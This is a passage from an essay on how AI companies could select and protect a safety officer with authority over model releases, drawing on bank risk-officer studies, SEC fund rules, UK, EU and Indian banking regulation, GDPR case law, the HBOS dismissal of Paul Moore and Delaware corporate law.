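The connection may not be causal. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a higher rank. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation, since banks that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions for years afterwards. They tried several statistical methods to separate the effect of the risk function from the effect of the bank's culture, and concluded that culture could not explain the whole connection. They also wrote that both effects are probably real and very hard to tell apart.

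When the study separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight and compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a statistically significant connection with tail risk. During the crisis years, the lower tail risk seemed to come mainly from better oversight by the board. The study is therefore weak evidence that a high-ranking officer makes a bank safer without an attentive board. High pay may show that the bank values the officer, but it is a poor sign of independence because it gives the officer more to lose.

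Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whether a bank's share returns were related to whom its risk officer reported to. They could establish this for 85 of the 372 North American banks in their data, most of them large. Shares in those 85 lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Having the officer on the executive board made no significant difference.

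These very large effects rest on very few banks. Seven of the 85 had an officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could produce much of the gap. At all six banks in the second group, the officer also sat on the executive board, which was more common at much bigger banks, so these six may have differed from the rest in ways that the adjustments missed. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out such hidden differences. They also measured shareholder returns, which are at best a rough guide to whether a bank was safe for anyone else.

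A later study had a better way to test for cause. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. Some banks already had what the law required, and others had to create it. Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues compared these two groups between 2005 and 2018, and also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it (*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023).

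In 83% of the 120 versions of the analysis, which used several measures of risk, the new post or committee had no significant effect. Risk fell significantly in 3% and rose significantly in 14%. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, found that risk fell after the law passed, but not because of the officers or committees.

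This counts against the idea that a company becomes safer simply by creating a safety post. It is weaker evidence against independence, because the study tested whether having a risk officer helped when the law required banks to have one. A bank could comply by appointing somebody whom the chief executive could ignore. The study did not compare officers who reported to the board with those who reported to the chief executive, so Aebi and colleagues' result still needs a proper replication.

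The trade press had reached a similar view from a single case. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy that year. The loss shows that having both is not enough, though it doesn't show that they are useless, since nobody knows what the bank would have lost without them.

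### Three difficult cases

Founders are a hard case for the definition because they can be almost impossible to dismiss and still have a great deal to lose. A founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $1 billion if a refusal cut the price by 5%. They could bear that loss in the sense that their daily life would hardly change, and the chief executive could do little else to them, so by this standard they are more independent than most employees. But $1 billion is a strong incentive to read ambiguous evidence generously, and the founder may not notice doing so. Unlike more job security, a second reviewer without shares might help, and so might a rule that the founder sell most of their stock before taking the post.

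An outsider with full protection could have the opposite weakness. A retired judge, for example, might have a fixed salary, no shares, no wish for another job, and protection from dismissal except for misconduct. The judge could refuse anything without personal risk, but might see only the summaries that the research staff prepare. If the judge could get the full results but would not understand them, the problem is competence, and technical advisers could help. If the head of research decides what the judge sees, the problem is independence, because someone with an interest in the outcome can steer the decision without arguing with the judge. A practical test is whether the officer could obtain, within a day or so, a result that the head of research would prefer to keep back.

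In the third case, the officer keeps the title, the salary and the right to refuse, but the company moves the officer's twelve analysts into product teams. Outsiders disagreed over whether something like this had happened to OpenAI's preparedness team in 2026. The officer can still withhold approval, but has no independent analysis to support the decision, while the chief executive has plenty. A refusal then looks stubborn, and an officer who refuses several times will lose credibility with the directors. Refusing has become riskier for the officer, even though the contract is the same and nobody has broken a rule about dismissal. To prevent this, the company would have to protect the team as well as the officer, for example by requiring the directors to hear from the officer in private before approving any large transfer of staff.

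## Who should choose the officer

A secure budget, fixed pay and protection against dismissal only help a safety officer who sometimes wants to refuse something. Whoever chooses the officer has a lot of influence over whether the company gets one who does.

The chief executive, the full board, or directors or trustees who are independent of management can choose the safety officer. A regulator may also have to approve the candidate before they start.

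### Whether selection matters more than tenure

A chief executive who wants few refusals can put pressure on a cautious officer or appoint someone who already agrees with them. Appointing an ally is easier because it requires no threats, triggers no rules about dismissal, and lets the officer truthfully say that they decide freely.

How often a safety officer objects to releases depends on both who is chosen and how well their job is protected. Suppose that over several years a company wants to release ten models that a careful outsider would stop. A cautious officer would object to eight of them, and an officer who shares the chief executive's outlook would object to two. Under pressure, either officer would drop half of their objections without job protection but keep them all with full protection.

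| Models stopped, out of ten | Without protection | With full protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious officer | 4 | 8 |
| Like-minded officer | 1 | 2 |

The cautious officer with no protection stops twice as many models as the like-minded officer with full protection. But if the like-minded officer would object to five models, that officer would stop all five with full protection, while the cautious officer would stop only four without it. Selection matters more than protection when the candidates differ widely and the pressure is mild. Specifically, the ratio of the like-minded officer's objections to the cautious officer's must be smaller than the fraction of objections that survives pressure. In the table, the ratio is a quarter and the fraction is a half.

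Strong protection from dismissal may be worse than none if the chief executive alone chooses the officer. A chief executive who knows they will be unable to dismiss the officer has more reason to pick an ally, and the protection then keeps that ally in place even if a later board wants somebody more careful.

However, an officer's views can change after the appointment. An optimist may read an alarming evaluation, or learn from an incident that the company's safeguards are weaker than they thought. If the like-minded officer in the example came to object to eight models, protection would lead to four extra refusals instead of one. The person making the appointment can also misjudge a candidate's views.

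This is a good reason to protect even an officer who seems to agree with everyone. But protection helps only if the officer is willing to change their mind, which again depends on how the officer is selected. A company should therefore decide who chooses the officer before it decides how much protection to give.

### Choice by the chief executive or the full board

The best argument for letting the chief executive choose is that the officer needs cooperation every day. An officer the chief executive trusts hears about a new model early and can often change a plan in conversation, without a formal refusal. The chief executive probably also knows the candidates' work better than any director does.

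The main danger is that the chief executive picks an ally, even in good faith. Most people think those who agree with them have good judgement, so a chief executive looking for good judgement will tend to choose someone who would have approved the company's recent releases. Outsiders can't easily spot the problem, because an ally may be very well qualified.

If the full board chooses the officer, the chief executive has to persuade several people. But the chief executive often sits on the board and may well supply the shortlist. Directors with a background in law or finance may be unable to tell whether a candidate's technical criticisms of an earlier model were sound, and will then probably rely on the chief executive's opinion. The board could reduce the chief executive's influence by running its own search, interviewing candidates in private and paying outside specialists to question them.

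Staff may also give little weight to the decisions of a board that seems to lack expertise. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the letter that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed in November 2023, three days after the board fired Sam Altman. The employees told the directors "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also wanted Altman back, and they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs if they left, so the letter is poor evidence of how competent the directors were. Still, a safety officer appointed by those directors would probably have lost much of their authority that week.

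### Choice by independent directors

American investment funds have given independent directors power over a similar post, the chief compliance officer, since 2004. A fund typically has no employees, and an outside firm, called the adviser, manages its money. The compliance officer often works for the adviser and so, like a safety officer, has to check their own employer's conduct.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, which regulates American financial markets, dealt with this conflict in Rule 38a-1. The text of the rule, which FindLaw publishes, requires each fund to name one person to administer its compliance policies. It also contains these provisions:

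- The board must approve the officer's appointment and pay, with the support of a majority of the independent directors (broadly, those without close ties to the adviser).
- Only the board can remove the officer, and again a majority of the independent directors must agree.
- At least once a year, the officer reports to the board in writing on how the policies worked and on every significant compliance problem.
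- At least once a year, the officer meets the independent directors separately.
- Nobody who works for the fund, its adviser or the firm that distributes its shares may coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the officer.

The SEC explained in 2003 that executives at fund advisers had overruled their compliance staff for business reasons. At some advisers, compliance staff had pointed out that certain investors were trading rapidly in and out of fund shares, which harmed the funds. The advisers did other business with those investors and let them continue. The compliance staff may have had no access to the funds' directors, or may have felt unable to approach them after their own managers had overruled them. Some fund managers asked the SEC to drop the requirement for board approval, and it refused.

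Rule 38a-1 protects the officer from managers but lets the directors dismiss them at any time. The SEC treated this as an advantage because an officer who hid a serious failure from the board would risk losing their job, and probably their career, since another board would be unlikely to approve them. That reasoning is sound as long as the directors want to hear bad news. If the directors of an AI company were as keen on a release as its managers, the same arrangement would leave the safety officer unprotected.

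Independent directors may choose a respectable outsider whom the engineers don't trust, and the engineers may then tell the officer as little as possible. The SEC considered a version of this problem when it decided not to require a fund's compliance officer to work only for the fund. It expected that an officer who did would depend on information filtered through the adviser's senior managers, who would be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a business decision. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *The Board/CCO Relationship* likewise notes that an effective officer needs a strong relationship with the adviser's staff.

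Independent directors could also appoint a respected engineer from inside the AI company, who would then owe the post to them and not to the chief executive. This seems better than appointing an outsider, unless the outsider already has the engineers' respect.

A company could write all five provisions into its bylaws. The ban on misleading the officer may be the most useful, because it would make hiding an evaluation a breach whatever happened to the model. A company's own ban would be weaker than the one in Rule 38a-1, which is a federal regulation. The 2003 explanation gives reasons for the rule's design, but it was written before any fund had tried the rule, so it isn't evidence of how well the rule has worked.

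### Mandatory safety committees

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, from universities, AI labs or elsewhere in the private sector. Fan and Nguyen model the committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees at listed companies, where the audit committee includes a financial expert. The safety committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies it.

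Such a committee would largely answer the objection that boards lack expertise. The proposal doesn't list choosing a safety officer among the committee's duties, but the committee would be well suited to it because its members could judge a candidate's technical arguments for themselves.

Finding the members would be harder. Fan and Nguyen suggest a public list of willing researchers on the website of the National Venture Capital Association. The association seems the wrong body to keep the list, since some of its investors may own stakes in the companies concerned. A member who came from one AI lab and hoped to work at another might also hesitate to offend the industry.

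State law is also a poor place for the requirement, because a company could avoid it by reincorporating in another state. A federal law or a stock exchange's listing rules would be harder to avoid. The rule would also have to define carefully which companies it covers, because a law about startups might not cover a listed company such as Anthropic.

### Approval by a regulator

A regulator doesn't depend on the company for its income or its members' seats, and it can compare candidates from the whole industry. It can also keep a record of people who hid problems at a previous employer.

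Britain uses this method for banks. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), in force since 24 April, a bank needs approval before anyone becomes its chief risk officer. The bank assesses and proposes a candidate, and the authority, which is part of the Bank of England, decides with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The candidate must have suitable skills, experience and personal characteristics. The authority also approves the director who chairs the bank's risk committee, who is one of the main people overseeing the officer.

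The regulator can veto an unsuitable candidate, but it can't make the bank propose the best one, and a well-qualified ally of the chief executive would presumably pass.

Banks have complained for years that approval is slow, though recent figures are fairly good. According to the FCA (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority decided 98% of applications to become a senior manager within two months in the latest quarter, and all of them within three. The FCA itself decided 94.7% within two months and 99.7% within three. But two months is a long time at an AI company, and longer than the six-week minimum Anthropic set for its delay in November 2026.

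A company would need a stand-in while it waited for the regulator to approve a new officer. British firms used to need approval within 12 weeks of an unexpected or temporary change, but since April they have only had to apply within that time. If AI companies had the same rule, a chief executive could release a model with the consent of a stand-in whom no regulator had examined. A law could prevent this by requiring the directors to approve releases until the new officer starts.

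A regulator may also come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call capture. Britain's current reforms show how political pressure can reduce the use of a veto, though they are not clear evidence of capture. In July 2025 the government proposed cutting the number of senior roles that need approval, as part of a strategy for economic growth. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that most respondents were in favour. Most of the organisations it lists are financial firms and their trade associations. A minority of respondents warned that firms might make unsuitable appointments under internal pressure, for example from a group's headquarters.

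The government decided to let regulators stop requiring their approval for appointments to some roles. The firm would instead assess the candidate itself and notify the regulator, which could still require approval at particular firms. On 22 October 2026 the two regulators published detailed proposals that would make the number of roles facing enhanced checks "fall significantly", according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026).

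The FCA acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports. Lawyers warn more bluntly that the reforms could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The bill needed for the reforms was still before the House of Commons on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), and the FCA expects to issue final rules in the first half of 2027. For now, a bank still needs approval for a new chief risk officer.

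There are sensible reasons to reduce these checks for minor posts. But a regulator of AI companies would probably face stronger pressure than a bank regulator, because it would oversee a handful of very valuable companies and have to hire many of its experts from them. Its approval seems more useful as a safeguard against bad appointments than as the main way to get good ones. Requiring that approval would also take new legislation, whereas any AI company could adopt the investment fund model on its own.

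### What to look for in a candidate

The SEC expects a fund's compliance officer to know securities law and to have enough seniority to make others follow the policies. For a safety officer, the equivalent of knowing the law is being able to read an evaluation and notice what it leaves out. The officer should be able to tell a weak test from a strong one without asking the team that ran it, but need not be an outstanding researcher.

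The officer should have no current role in building or selling models. A candidate who has such a role can give it up on appointment, but someone who has just led the training of a model should probably leave the first decisions about that model to a deputy.

The company could limit how many of its shares the officer may own and require them to sell the rest before starting. A blind trust, whose manager invests without telling the owner, would help little if the officer knew that it still held mostly the company's shares.

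Few people may meet all these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people have the technical skill. If only a quarter of them have no product role, and a fifth of those would give up their shares, ten are left, and some of the ten won't want the job. Personal liability could reduce the number further. British financial firms told the UK government that its rules on individual accountability discouraged candidates from abroad, especially Americans.

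The board should search for skill and judgement, and make other conditions, such as leaving a product team and selling shares, part of the contract. This can enlarge the pool of candidates, because a good candidate can meet those conditions within a reasonable time if the company pays them properly, while technical experience takes years to acquire.

Judgement is hard to assess in an interview. One way to test it could be to give candidates an old risk assessment with known mistakes, see which ones they find, and then give them new evidence to see whether they revise their opinion. Their record may also help. It is a good sign if a candidate has opposed a release they stood to gain from, or has withdrawn an objection when the evidence went against it. If an officer objected to everything, the engineers would soon stop listening, and the directors would learn nothing from another objection.

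### A company controlled by its founders

When a company's chief executive is a founder with enough votes to elect the whole board, it makes little difference whether the chief executive or the board chooses the safety officer, because the founder can replace directors who reject their candidate. Independent directors are little better able to resist, because even those with no financial ties to the founder depend on the founder's votes for their seats. A law requiring three of them to be safety experts would not change who elects them.

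A regulator is the only one of the four that the founder can't outvote. But the founder still proposes the candidates and, if the regulator rejects one, can propose another with the same views. The founder might even prefer to leave the post empty, unless the law forbids the company to release models without an approved officer.

Anthropic is different because its founders control the general vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. The directors it elects could approve the safety officer's appointment and pay, much as independent directors do at an investment fund. The founders would still have some influence. Anthropic said in 2023 that its own board had chosen the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees elect their successors, so that influence should fade with time, though people often choose successors who resemble them.

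Without new legislation, Anthropic's best option is probably to have the Trust's directors choose the officer, from candidates they find themselves and any the chief executive suggests. The chief executive would comment on each candidate, because he or she must work with the officer, but would have no veto. The directors would need technical advisers and enough confidence to turn down a founder. A founder could still apply, but would have to give up their other job and sell most of their shares, which few would probably accept.

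## Protection against dismissal

A chief executive may regret appointing even a well-chosen safety officer the first time the officer refuses to approve a model. Suppose the officer refuses three weeks before a planned release, and the chief executive decides to find someone more agreeable. If the officer has no protection, the chief executive can dismiss them in an afternoon, and a successor can approve the model the next day.

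Most protections make dismissal slower, but not impossible, by adding people whom the chief executive has to persuade. If dismissal takes two months, the chief executive can't use it to push through a release planned for three weeks' time, as long as the officer keeps their sign-off authority until the process is over. The officer loses most of this protection if the company can suspend them in the meantime and let a stand-in sign.

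### Six protections, from weak to strong

1. Notice to the board. The chief executive has to tell the directors about the dismissal, which may mean no more than an awkward conversation. Notice beforehand is worth more than notice afterwards, because a director who objects can still try to stop it.
2. Board approval. The chief executive needs a majority of the directors, and the officer may get a chance to speak to them. This is a formality if the directors usually defer to the chief executive. It means more if most of the independent directors must agree, as the SEC requires for compliance officers at investment funds.
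3. Public disclosure of the reasons. The chief executive has to give an explanation that employees, journalists and investors can question. A company can still publish something vague, so this works best if the officer is free to contradict it.
4. Discussion with a regulator. A regulator can ask for documents and hear the officer in private, and the chief executive knows that it has other powers over the company.
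5. Removal for cause. The company needs a reason from an agreed list, and a court or arbitrator can decide whether the reason is true. A chief executive who has the whole board's support can still fail.
6. Consent of an outside body. The company cannot dismiss the officer on its own even if it has a good reason. EU institutions, for example, need the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor to dismiss their own data protection officers.

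The order is approximate. Requiring approval by directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could protect an officer at Anthropic better than a loosely written list of causes for dismissal. Discussion with a regulator offers little protection if the regulator can't act on what it hears, and the United States has no regulator that supervises AI companies as closely as bank regulators supervise banks.

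### The rules for banks

The Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, covered the removal of risk officers in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). It restated the principles in January 2026 in *Corporate governance* (2026). They ask the following of a bank:

- The board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, and any other change to the position.
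- If the officer is removed, the bank should disclose this publicly.
- The bank should also discuss the reasons with its supervisor.
- The board or its risk committee should review and approve the officer's performance, pay and budget.

A bank has to announce that its risk officer has left, but it can disclose the reasons to its supervisor alone. There is a case for this in banking, since news that a risk officer left after a quarrel about bad loans could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. An AI company has no depositors, so it has less excuse for keeping the reasons private.

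The principles are guidelines that each country's authorities apply as they see fit. They don't limit the reasons for dismissal, so the directors can approve dismissing a risk officer for being too cautious, as long as they publish a short announcement and meet with the supervisor.

The EU has made part of this binding law. Its directive on *Prudential Supervision* already barred a bank from removing its head of risk management without prior approval from the "management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors acting as overseers of the executives. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/36/EU* (2024) extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. It also requires all three departments to be independent of the executives and able to warn the supervising directors directly.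 Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the amendment, Directive (EU) 2024/1619, into national law.

A chief executive must get the directors' approval before dismissing the officer. But the provision on removal does not list acceptable reasons or require the reasons to be published. In a company with a single board, the wording is also less clear about whether a chief executive who is a director may vote.

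In June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (2026) proposed stronger rules. Banks would ordinarily appoint a chief risk officer for at least three years and would need board approval to remove or transfer the officer sooner. They would have to report any early transfer, removal or exit to the central bank within five working days, with the reasons. If a head of compliance or internal audit were leaving early, the bank would have to notify the central bank at least five working days beforehand, so the regulator could ask questions while the person still held the job. The central bank invited comments until 9 July, according to Informist's *RBI moots tighter governance rules in draft consolidated control norms*. The draft rules would take effect on 1 January 2027.

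### Paul Moore and HBOS

In 2004 Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland. He monitored whether its executives followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, and reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis. In January 2004 the FSA told HBOS that its controls lagged behind the industry's, and temporarily raised the bank's required capital ratio from 9% to 9.5%.

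That year HBOS restructured its risk department and created a more senior post, group risk director. On 25 October Ellis told the FSA in confidence that Jo Dawson would fill the post and that Moore would report to her. Two weeks later the bank told Moore that he was redundant. On 10 November the chief executive, James Crosby, told the FSA that Moore had agreed to leave. These dates come from *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official history of the bank's collapse by the FSA's two successors, the FCA and PRA.

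Dawson was not a technical risk specialist, and she had previously run advisory sales, one of the areas her new department had to check. When an FSA supervisor raised concerns about her, Crosby replied that Dawson needed to succeed in the job to use it as a "launch pad" for a more senior one. An officer who hopes for promotion has a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive.

On 20 December Moore went to the FSA with his solicitor. He alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and for raising concerns, that Crosby had ignored the bank's personnel policies, and that Dawson was unfit for her post. He also said the retail division had a culture of resisting challenge. The FSA delayed its approval of Dawson and consulted HBOS about an outside investigation.

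HBOS gave the investigation to the accounting firm KPMG, which was the bank's auditor and Moore's former employer. KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. In April 2005 it reported that it had seen no evidence that HBOS had made Moore redundant for doing his job too well. It thought his poor relationships with important colleagues were a key factor. The non-executive directors had criticised him so strongly that KPMG considered the case against him largely incontestable. By then the FSA had approved Dawson, based on KPMG's preliminary findings.

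Crosby later told a parliamentary commission that the bank had in no way removed Moore for being "a source of challenge", The Herald reported. Moore answered, in a response published by the journalist Ian Fraser, that the bank could not have made his role redundant because the regulator required it. The regulator did require somebody to carry out the compliance function, but it did not insist on Moore or on his particular post, and HBOS put Dawson forward. A company can therefore use a reorganisation to remove a person while still meeting the regulator's requirements.

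HBOS failed in October 2008. In February 2009, Moore's evidence to Parliament became public and Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA, as *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* describes. In 2013 the parliamentary commission called the bank's risk function "a cardinal area of weakness", as quoted in Bright Law's *Case study*. In 2015 the FCA and PRA concluded that KPMG had been an inappropriate choice of investigator even by the standards of 2004, but they thought its investigation had been comprehensive and that the FSA had reasonably relied on it.

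These findings don't settle why HBOS dismissed Moore. Neither does the bank's collapse, because his complaint to the FSA was mainly about the retail division, and he said he had got on well with the other divisions. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) gives the commission's estimate that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent regardless of its funding problems, so the bank might well have failed even if it had kept him.

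Another risk specialist, Angela Smith, who oversaw financial and operational risk, left in 2005, as Moore had before her. In March of that year she told the FSA that senior managers put little weight on improving risk management in the business. Smith had also wanted Dawson's job, and her supervisors at the FSA wondered whether that had affected her opinion. The FSA took her concerns seriously but doesn't seem to have investigated them much further.

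Board approval would probably not have saved Moore, given what the non-executive directors thought of him. HBOS did inform the regulator, the FSA, but Crosby first told it that the departure was agreed, and it only got Moore's detailed account six weeks later. A rule requiring the regulator to interview the officer before a dismissal takes effect would have been more useful. A rule allowing removal only for cause would have changed the most, because redundancy would not have been an acceptable reason. HBOS would have had to argue before an independent judge that Moore's poor relationships made him unable to do the job, though it might have won.

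A safety officer has to challenge colleagues, and will often have poor relationships with some of them as a result. A list of grounds for dismissal that includes "loss of confidence" or "breakdown of working relationships" therefore gives the officer very little protection.

### Data protection officers in Europe

European data protection law forbids dismissal for one particular reason. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It requires public bodies, and companies whose main activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation and monitors whether it obeys the law, but cannot veto a project. Article 38 gives the officer these protections:

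- The organisation must ensure that nobody instructs the officer on how to carry out the role.
- It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for carrying it out.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
- Any other duties the officer has must not create a conflict of interests.

In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "penalise" broadly. A delayed promotion, a withheld benefit or a threat can count. An employer may still dismiss an officer for something unrelated to their duties, such as theft or harassment.

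A company that dismisses an officer for being difficult will rarely admit it. It will give another reason, which the officer then has to prove false. Germany deals with this problem by going further than the GDPR. A company that is legally required to have a data protection officer can end the officer's appointment or employment only for just cause, meaning grounds serious enough for immediate dismissal. The officer's employment remains protected for a year after they leave the role. German law gives similar protection to the officers who oversee major-accident risks at industrial plants.

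In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a country may do this. Leistritz, a German company, had dismissed the head of its legal team, who was also its data protection officer, about six months into the job. The company said it was reorganising and would outsource its legal advice and data protection work. The lower German courts held that this was not just cause.

The Court of Justice ruled that national law may require just cause for dismissing a data protection officer, even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's data protection work. But this protection must not undermine the GDPR's aims, as it would if it prevented an employer from dismissing an officer who no longer had the necessary skills or failed to do the job properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided the case in the officer's favour.

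HBOS had also attributed Moore's departure to a reorganisation. Under the German rule, that explanation would probably have failed, even if it was sincere. The rule burdens employers who have an honest reason to reorganise, but it spares the officer from proving the chief executive's real motive.

*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned removal from the role, not dismissal from the company. The data protection officer of X-FAB, a chip manufacturer, also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. A state data protection authority asked X-FAB to remove the officer because it considered the two roles incompatible, and X-FAB complied. The Court of Justice again accepted the German requirement of just cause. It added that a conflict of interests may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts must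 judge this case by case, and the Federal Labour Court later held that chairing the works council did conflict with the role.

The same test would work well for safety officers. A chief science officer who decides which models the company builds would probably fail it.

Because the case shows that a conflict of interests can justify removing an officer, a company could appoint someone with a second job, tolerate it for years, and then use the conflict as grounds for dismissal after the officer's first refusal. The directors should therefore settle any conflicts before the appointment. They could also agree that the officer may resolve a later conflict by giving up the other job.

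Companies may accept strong protection for data protection officers partly because those officers can only advise. An AI company would give up much more by granting the same protection to someone who can stop its main product.

### What a Delaware company can promise

No American law gives an AI company's safety officer protection against dismissal like that found in German law, so a company that wants to offer such protection has to bind itself to it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, like most large American corporations.

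Section 142 of Delaware's General Corporation Law leaves officers' titles, duties and terms largely to the bylaws and the board. An officer serves until a successor takes over, or until the officer's "earlier resignation or removal". The section does not specify who may remove an officer or on what grounds. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, expressly lets the board remove an officer at any time, with or without cause. Delaware lawyers generally assume that the board has the same power by default, since section 141 puts the company's business under the board's direction. A five-year term alone therefore gives an officer very little security in Delaware.

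A company can put a stronger promise in several places.

| Form of the promise | What it adds | How the company can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A record of what the directors intended | Another resolution |
| Employment contract | Money if the company breaks it | Paying |
| Bylaw | Grounds for a court to declare a removal invalid | An amendment, which the directors can often make themselves |
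| Charter | The same grounds, with the most legal weight | An amendment, which normally needs the board and a shareholder vote |
| Agreement with a shareholder | A requirement for that shareholder's consent | The shareholder's agreement to a change |

A contract is the easiest protection to obtain and often the least useful. American courts rarely order an employer to keep employing somebody, so an officer dismissed in breach of contract normally gets damages instead. An officer with a three-year contract at $2 million a year who is dismissed after one year can claim up to $4 million, minus whatever they earn or could reasonably have earned elsewhere. That is a small sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so the contract may not stop it from dismissing an officer who is delaying a model's release.

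A promise in the charter or bylaws can bring a dismissed officer closer to reinstatement than a contract can. Under section 225, an officer may ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to decide whether a removal was valid. If the chief executive dismissed an officer whom only the independent directors could remove, the court can declare that the officer still holds the post. The officer may not keep it for long, because the company can repeat the dismissal using the correct procedure.

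The law is unsettled on how far a company can restrict its directors. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers, because it interfered too much with the board's management of the company. A bylaw that let shareholders block a removal might face the same objection. It is safer to put such a protection in the charter, since section 141 allows the charter to change how the board's powers work. It is still uncertain how a court would treat a charter that forced directors to keep an officer they honestly believed was harming the company.

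Since August 2024, section 122(18) of Delaware's General Corporation Law has also allowed a company to agree with a current or future shareholder not to take certain actions without the consent of that shareholder or someone else. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share in Anthropic, so Anthropic could probably agree not to remove its Responsible Scaling Officer, or change the post, without the Trust's consent. This would give the officer the sixth and strongest kind of protection without new legislation. However, the courts have had little time to interpret the provision, and directors are still bound by their duties to the company when deciding whether to make or keep such an agreement.

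Anthropic's safety officer would probably be most secure if the charter allowed only the directors elected by the Trust to remove the officer, and only for cause, and if an agreement gave the Trust itself a say in the decision. A smaller company without such a trust could at least require in its charter that the independent directors approve any dismissal.

### Why whistleblower law is not enough

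Whistleblower law mostly applies after a company has punished someone for reporting wrongdoing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, an employee of a listed company who suffers retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud can win reinstatement and back pay. The employee first has to complain to the Department of Labor, and a contested case can take years. By then, the company will probably have released the model that the safety officer raised concerns about, and the officer may not want the job back.

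The officer must also have reported wrongdoing that the law covers, but a reckless release may be legal. A rule on removal applies whatever the disagreement was about, and before the officer has left.

Moore's experience was typical in some ways. The FSA told him at their meeting that confidentiality prevented it from explaining how it would follow up his allegations. HBOS settled his whistleblowing claim in 2005, and he has said that the terms barred him from speaking about it. The public learned of his warnings in 2009, after the bank had collapsed.

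Whistleblower law is worth having because it covers the safety officer's analysts, and few companies would give each of them a protected post. It also gives a dismissed officer some bargaining power. But a company still needs rules on who can dismiss the officer.

### Officers who ought to go

One objection to strong protection is that it also protects officers who deserve to lose the job, such as one who misses serious problems or one who keeps asking for another evaluation and never approves anything. If the company can remove an officer only for cause, it may have to spend months proving its case while competitors release their models.

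The list of causes for dismissal should cover the clearest cases: misconduct, incapacity and persistent failure to do the work, such as repeatedly missing deadlines for decisions. It should exclude refusals made in good faith, or the chief executive could describe any refusal as a failure to do the work. The Court of Justice took a similar position in *Leistritz*, accepting strong protection against dismissal for data protection officers, but not for those who can no longer do the job.

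A list of permitted causes for dismissal does not help much when an officer is honest and diligent but has poor judgement. One solution is to let the independent directors overrule a particular refusal to sign off a release, in writing and with reasons. The company can then correct a bad decision without dismissing the officer. This weakens the officer's sign-off authority, but the directors have to take responsibility for the release, and the same officer still examines the next model. For most companies this seems better than having an officer whom nobody can overrule or one whom the chief executive can replace.

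A chief executive who can't dismiss a safety officer might reorganise the role instead, and a rule about dismissal alone would not prevent this. The Basel Committee's principles address the problem by requiring the board or its risk committee to approve "other changes" to the risk officer's position as well as dismissal. An AI company could adopt the same rule and list the changes that need approval, such as narrowing the officer's powers or changing who the officer reports to.

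Protection against dismissal would also need to stop the chief executive from leaving the post empty after an officer goes. The Reserve Bank of India's (2026) final rules on compliance departments require banks to plan for succession so that compliance officers' posts do not stay vacant. An AI company's directors could name a deputy in advance to take over with full powers on the day the officer leaves.

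Negotiated exits are harder to prevent. The chief executive might offer an officer $5 million to resign, and a tired officer might reasonably accept. Rules about dismissal would not apply, because the officer resigned. Hanretty and Koop's findings on agency heads suggest that such exits may be quite common where formal removal is difficult.

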